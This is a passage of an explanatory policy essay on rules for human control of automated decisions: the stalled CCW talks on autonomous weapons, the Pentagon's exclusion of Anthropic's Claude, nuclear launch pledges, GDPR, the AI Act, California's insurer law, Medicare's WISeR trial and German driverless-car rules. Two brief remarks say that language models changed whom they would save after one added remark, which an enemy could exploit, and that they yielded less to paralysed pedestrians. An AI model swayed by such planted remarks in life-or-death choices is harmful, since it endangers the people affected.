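Russia began by objecting to the agenda, after spending the previous week trying to restrict when observers could speak. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that its real target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia said the EU was politicising the discussion. Ireland answered that Russia's conditions would give it a "prospective veto" over what observers said. The talks went ahead informally to get round the dispute.

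Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording then changed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence is clear enough:

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
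| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, after 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by the end. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

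### What the objectors said

Russia had given its reasons at the preparatory meeting in September. The United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records the Russian delegate arguing that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that nobody has made a convincing case for preventive restrictions. He thought the weapons could reduce the harm that war does. He accepted that human control matters, but said each state should choose its form. In an earlier working paper, the Russian Federation (2024) praised the CCW for balancing humanitarian concerns against "legitimate national security interests" through consensus.

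Letting each state decide what counts as control makes the rule almost impossible to break. Russia could say that an officer who switched on a drone on Monday controlled what it attacked on Thursday, and other countries would have no standard by which to object.

The United States wanted five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. It argued that states can adopt such rules, and update them as technology changes, faster than they can a treaty, and that a treaty would put countries that ratified it under different laws from those that didn't. In September its delegate had said the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when an army must review a weapon again after modifying it.

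The point about speed is partly right, because a protocol that named particular sensors or software would soon be out of date. It applies less to limits on area and duration, which don't depend on how a weapon works. Five more years of work on the rules would also weaken their main advantage, which is speed.

Turkey was the most direct, telling the experts that their work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. It also said that references to human control must not be read as requiring constant, direct control, and that no state should have to share source code or training data. India had other concerns. It wanted to avoid stigmatising new technology or obstructing legitimate research, and it pointed out that countries face different security situations. A country with a hostile neighbour and too few soldiers can reasonably fear being left unprotected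 if it gives up a weapon that the neighbour keeps.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Israel also resisted binding rules. In public, at the September meeting, Britain, South Korea and Japan each asked for a way forward that could win broad support or consensus, without rejecting a treaty. Because Russia could withhold its consent, this had much the same effect as rejecting one. France proposed a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, and Germany proposed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

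### What "elaborate" commits states to

The decision commits states to keep working on a text. According to Jurist, the expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft it, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The members will then have to decide, again by consensus. Until then, the Geneva decision does not require any state to give up or restrict any weapon, and no state has promised to accept the result.

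The change of verb may matter less than it first seemed. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. But that mandate named a convention from the start, and the committee could decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Losing the word "protocol" was a greater setback for the supporters than the change of verb, because the Geneva mandate names only "an instrument". Every member also has a veto.

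Officials from Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained that states had merely agreed to talk for a 14th year. The Swiss are right that this is the first time the group has had to work on an instrument rather than elements of one. However, Russia and the United States can each still stop it from becoming law, and neither has signalled that it will change its mind by 2028.

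Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, urged Norway and others to prepare such a process before the conference opened. They could agree on strong rules quickly because no country would have a veto. But the countries that build most of the weapons would probably stay away. South Africa, which wants negotiations, has also warned against moving the talks outside the CCW for fear of deepening divisions.

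The mine treaty shows what such a process can achieve and how it can fail. Most countries joined and many destroyed their stocks, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out. In 2025, five European members bordering Russia decided to leave because they wanted mines to defend themselves. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be under the same strain if only one side in a war had signed it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

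Without a treaty, a supplier's contract may be the only rule that forbids a particular use. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work with its model Claude but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include the phrase "any lawful use" in AI contracts.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's opinion to describe what followed. On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems created a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

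Part of the dispute, as in Geneva, was whether the law is enough. No American law bans autonomous weapons, and the department's directive allows them after review, so "any lawful use" includes them. The department's spokesman said it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Anthropic wanted a written limit, which would bind the department even if its intentions changed.

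Amodei's public statement of 26 February suggests that Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly on practical grounds. He said that they might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough and proper safeguards did not yet exist. He added that Anthropic had offered to help with research to make them more reliable. Leo would ban such weapons even if they never made a mistake, whereas Amodei's objection would disappear once the models and safeguards were good enough. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was closer to one of principle, because he considered it incompatible with democratic values.

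The concern about reliability is reasonable. Language models have changed their choices about whom to save because of one added remark, and an enemy would look for remarks that had this effect. But someone has to decide when a model is reliable enough. Anthropic knows more about its model's faults, while the Defense Department knows more about war and answers to an elected president. The department could reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. That justifies buying a different model, but less clearly justifies calling the supplier a security risk. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

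The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. The appeals court was deciding only whether the department could exclude Claude and did not rule on whether autonomous weapons are acceptable.

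In October, while the exclusion was still in force, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Whatever the court decides, a contract is a fragile way to restrict weapons, because it covers only one supplier's product and the Pentagon can turn to another supplier.

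### Who may launch a nuclear weapon

Nuclear powers have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement, and neither is an enforceable treaty.

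The governments gave up little by making these promises. A president gains nothing by letting a computer start a nuclear war, and leaders have always wanted to keep that power even from their own generals. Armies, by contrast, want autonomous drones, which can, for example, attack when the enemy has jammed their radios. There are also only nine nuclear powers, whereas many countries and armed groups can build drones.

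Human review is also more practical for a nuclear launch than for battlefield targeting. A launch is one decision that a leader may never have to make, and a government can prepare for it for decades, while an army at war may select hundreds of targets a day. The argument that machines make fewer errors has almost no evidence behind it here, because nobody has a record of nuclear decisions that could show a machine does better. A government also can't correct the software after the first mistake.

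The best-known case in favour of human review is from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles than the handful the system showed, and ground radar didn't confirm them. One good decision doesn't show that officers are usually right, but Petrov had a reason to doubt the machine and evidence from another source, both of which an effective reviewer needs.

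The case for human control of nuclear weapons is that a mistaken launch could kill millions and nobody could call it back. Dignity matters little here, because a president who orders a nuclear strike doesn't treat the people under it as individuals any more than a computer would. The risk of a mistaken launch is why the word "informing" in the 2022 statement matters. If AI filters the satellite data and a president has ten minutes to respond, he may be the only one who can order a launch and still be unable to tell whether the missiles on the screen are real.

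## Rules on automated decisions about patients, credit and road users

Laws outside war seldom ban delegating decisions to automated systems outright, partly because someone refused a loan can ask the bank to reconsider, while the target of a missile has no such recourse. These laws usually require a person to take part in the decision, let the person affected contest it, or restrict what the system may take into account.

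### When a credit score is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to banning automated decisions. Its Article 22 protects people from decisions made entirely by computer that have legal effects on them or affect them about as seriously. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, they can usually have a human step in, give their side and contest the result.

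A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by buying credit scores from another company and having a clerk send the refusals. The bank could then say that a clerk decided, and the other company could say that it only calculated the scores.

A lender refused a man credit because of his score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and he asked SCHUFA to explain how it had scored him. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, according to the law firm TLT, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If the Court had ruled otherwise, the man would have had nobody to question, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have counted as making a decision. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle,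 according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so people don't have to invoke it to be protected.

Under the ruling, who made a decision depends on how people use the score, not on who signs the letter. By the same reasoning, the hospital's ranking program made the decision if the doctor on duty almost always called the patient at the top of its list.

It is less clear how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. Suppose two banks buy the same scores, and one refuses 98 out of 100 low scorers while the other refuses 60. The score is probably a decision at the first bank and may not be one at the second, although the agency did the same calculation for both and may not know how either used it. The exceptions also leave room for delegating decisions to machines. Michalsons, another law firm, notes that the judges sent the case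 back to a German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether national law exempts this kind of scoring. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records that Britain has gone further, replacing Article 22 with provisions that allow more automated decisions as long as people can contest them.

The right to contest a decision helps most when the decision rests on a mistake. If a credit agency has confused a woman with a debtor of the same name, a clerk can correct this in minutes. But if her score is low because she has moved house four times and people who move often tend to miss payments, she has no error to correct. The clerk may feel sorry for her but still have no reason to consider her a better risk than her score indicates.

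### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those that score people's credit or assess their claims to public benefits. Under Article 14, the company that makes such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it is working badly
- stay alert to automation bias
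- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- stop it safely.

The organisation using the system must then give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

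Article 14's requirement is much better than asking for a signature. An overseer who understands the system and has the power to overrule it comes close to meeting the tracing condition for meaningful human control. But Article 14 is about what the overseer is able to do, so a bank could satisfy it with one who approves every refusal. Because reviewers readily defer to machines, a stricter rule would also make the bank test whether the overseer catches errors. A second person confirming a face match may not add much if both people look at the same blurred photograph after a computer has told them who it is.

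Article 14 is untested because it doesn't apply yet. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley says that regulation entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will get a grace period, so some people will deal with older, exempt systems for longer.

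### Who may refuse treatment

California has a simpler rule for health insurers. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny or modify a request for treatment on grounds of medical necessity. The law took effect on 1 January 2025. It doesn't ban insurers from using AI (Open Minds, *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*).

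The restriction applies to refusals, so an automated system has more freedom to approve care than to refuse it. This makes sense if a wrong refusal is the worse error. It may leave someone in pain or unable to walk, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

In *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that AI can reinforce human bias and mask it with "the guise of mathematical neutrality". That risk is a good reason to inspect the formula, but a weaker one for having a doctor approve its refusals. Researchers found the bias in the American health algorithm by comparing thousands of patients, and a doctor looking at one patient's score could hardly have noticed it. AGORA's *California SB 1120* lists other provisions in the law, on clinical criteria, non-discrimination, transparency and auditability, which are better suited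 to this problem.

No law of this kind can ensure "that the human element will always determine quality medical treatments for patients", although a statement on a page from Senator Becker's office says this one does. The doctor may work for the insurer and could refuse 100 requests in a morning on a computer's advice.

A lawsuit in Minnesota shows how hard it can be to find out who really made a decision about a patient's care. UnitedHealthcare sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are government-funded health insurance for older Americans provided by private companies. Its nH Predict tool estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital and gives a target discharge date. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fell at home and fractured his leg and ankle. His doctor recommended physical therapy.

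The patients and their families allege that the tool has a 90 percent error rate, that the company knows this, and that it set targets to stop employees from deviating from the predictions (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, they also allege that the company disciplined or fired employees who didn't follow the tool, and that refusals cost plaintiffs up to $70,000 each. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the news site STAT that managers wanted rehabilitation stays to be within 1 percent of the predicted length. If this applied to each patient, an employee could have adjusted a 20-day stay by less than five hours. The company has said that it uses the tool only as a guide.

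The alleged error rate needs care because people usually calculate such figures from appeals. A June letter from Representative DelBene's office (2026) cites a federal audit in which 95 percent of refusals of post-hospital care in Medicare Advantage were overturned on appeal. But if an insurer refused 1,000 patients, 20 appealed and 19 of them won, the success rate would be 95 percent and we would still know little about the other 980 refusals. Perhaps only patients with the clearest cases appealed, or many of the others were too ill to fill in the forms.

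The court has not decided whether any of these allegations are true. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. Chipman and Graham's *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026) explains that the plan documents had told members that clinicians would make coverage decisions, so the question is whether the company kept that promise. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over a wide range of internal documents. In September the two sides were still preparing expert evidence, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose theirs.

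Even if the families win, they will have shown only that the insurer broke a promise, not that it is wrong to let a program decide how long an old man needs therapy. An insurer that told its members software would decide could presumably defeat this claim, though other Medicare rules might still stop it from doing so. California's law applies regardless of what the insurer promised, but it probably wouldn't have helped Lokken even if he had lived there, because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage plans.

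### Paying companies for refusals

Traditional Medicare, which the US government runs directly, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating patients. Since January 2026, a six-year trial called WISeR has introduced this requirement in six states for a small set of procedures, including steroid injections for back pain. Private companies, mostly technology firms, review the requests, and the government encourages them to use AI. *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, states that a human clinician must review every refusal and that patients can appeal once Medicare denies a claim.

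The companies receive a percentage of the savings. Suppose one keeps 10 percent and reviews 200 requests for a $1,000 procedure, 50 of which don't meet Medicare's criteria. It earns $100 for each refusal and nothing for each approval. A careful company would refuse only those 50 and earn $5,000, while a careless one that refused 100, half of them wrongly, would earn $10,000. Government records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group, show that a low quality score cuts payments by only 5 to 10 percent, so the careless company would still earn at least $9,000 before appeals. A company also loses its payment for any refusal that a patient overturns on appeal, but even with the full 10 percent cut, patients would have to overturn 45 of the 50 wrong refusals before the careless company earned less than the careful one.

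CMS also tries to discourage this by auditing decisions and making the companies process repeated requests at their own expense, and it can expel them from the trial for inaccuracy. These measures may work, but they have to overcome the incentive in the payment formula. The human clinician is in a difficult position too, because she checks refusals for a company that earns money from them.

The early months went badly, and by March CMS had sent warnings to four of the six companies, Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, though it was supposed to decide within three. Figures from the University of Washington's medical system, published by Senator Cantwell's office, show that urgent approvals went from taking one day to taking 15 to 20. The warnings don't establish that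 patients lost care they needed, but EFF's records include doctors' accounts of patients crying in pain while they waited.

The first study of the results appeared in October 2026. Researchers at Minnesota and Brown used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country over the first six months. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections fell by 15 percent and other targeted services by about 20 percent. Use of services that the government had planned to include but left out did not fall, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the drop. The drop in injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first three months to 9 percent in the next three.

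The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, describes all the procedures as low-value but accepts that some patients might benefit from them. The study also compared AI-assisted approval with almost no approval requirement, rather than with approval by people, so it can't show what the AI contributed. In Ohio, the company had told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, so any drop there in those weeks may have come from doctors put off by the paperwork.

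In May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that Medicare's regular contractors approve or deny a claim according to the company's decision. The auditors were concerned with private companies rather than machines, but like the judges in the SCHUFA case, they attributed the decision to the company that effectively made it, even though another organisation formally issued the refusal.

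### Whom a driverless car may not prefer

German law lets driverless cars decide how to act when lives are at risk, but restricts the values built into them. A 2021 law allows these cars on public roads in approved areas. Their accident-avoidance systems must put human life above everything else. If a car can't avoid endangering one person or another, its system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics such as age or sex. An ethics commission set up by the transport ministry had recommended this in 2017.

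The idea is well established in German law. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, partly because doing so would treat the passengers as mere objects. Programming a car to steer towards an old man because he has fewer years left would arguably treat him the same way.

Programming a car to ignore age is a moral choice, not a neutral one. In the Moral Machine survey, people around the world tended to spare the young, and the fair-innings argument supports that preference. German legislators took the opposing view, that each life counts the same however much of it is left. Engineers could not have settled the question for them, because both views are consistent with every fact about the crash.

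Forbidding a car to consider age or frailty can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a car must hit either a young adult, who would have a 20 percent chance of dying, or a frail old man, who would have a 60 percent chance. Over 100 such crashes, a car that always hit the younger person would kill about 20 people, while one that chose at random would kill about 40. A defender of the rule can reply that young people shouldn't be hit just because they are more likely to survive, and that real cars will hardly ever face this choice. Both replies are reasonable, but the first is a view about fairness.

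The rule is also hard to enforce. It clearly forbids code that subtracts points for age, but a system that learned to drive from examples may treat people differently without being programmed to. Language models similarly yielded less often to paralysed pedestrians. Regulators could test for this by running the same simulated crash many times and changing only the pedestrian.

### What each rule protects

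Suppose each of these rules applied to the hospital with one free place, and the woman whom the program ranked second could choose one of them:

| Rule | What she could demand | What this mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A person who hears her objections and looks again | Accountability |
| AI Act Article 14 | A doctor who understands the list and may depart from it | Accuracy, if the doctor can spot errors |
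| California's law | A qualified clinician who makes the refusal | Accountability |
| A rule like Germany's | A ranking that ignores personal characteristics | Dignity |

Lawyers often connect Article 22 with dignity too. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes it as protecting people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". Article 22's exceptions fit this purpose badly. An automated decision might not degrade someone who consents to it. But if such decisions do degrade people, it is odd that a company may impose one because it is necessary for a contract. The exceptions make more sense if the main purpose is to give people a human to argue with.

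The first three rules would help the woman if the program had used the wrong blood test. But they would do little for her if the hospital still wanted to save as many years of life as possible, because a doctor reviewing her case could apply the same formula and also refuse her.

Only a rule like Germany's would change the formula, but it would exclude too much. A car can drive well while ignoring nearly everything about the people in front of it, but a hospital needs to know about its patients to treat them. Under such a rule, the hospital could no longer rank patients by expected years of life, which depend on age and health. It also couldn't rank them by urgency, which depends on health too and was the patient's best argument. It would have to use waiting time or a lottery instead.
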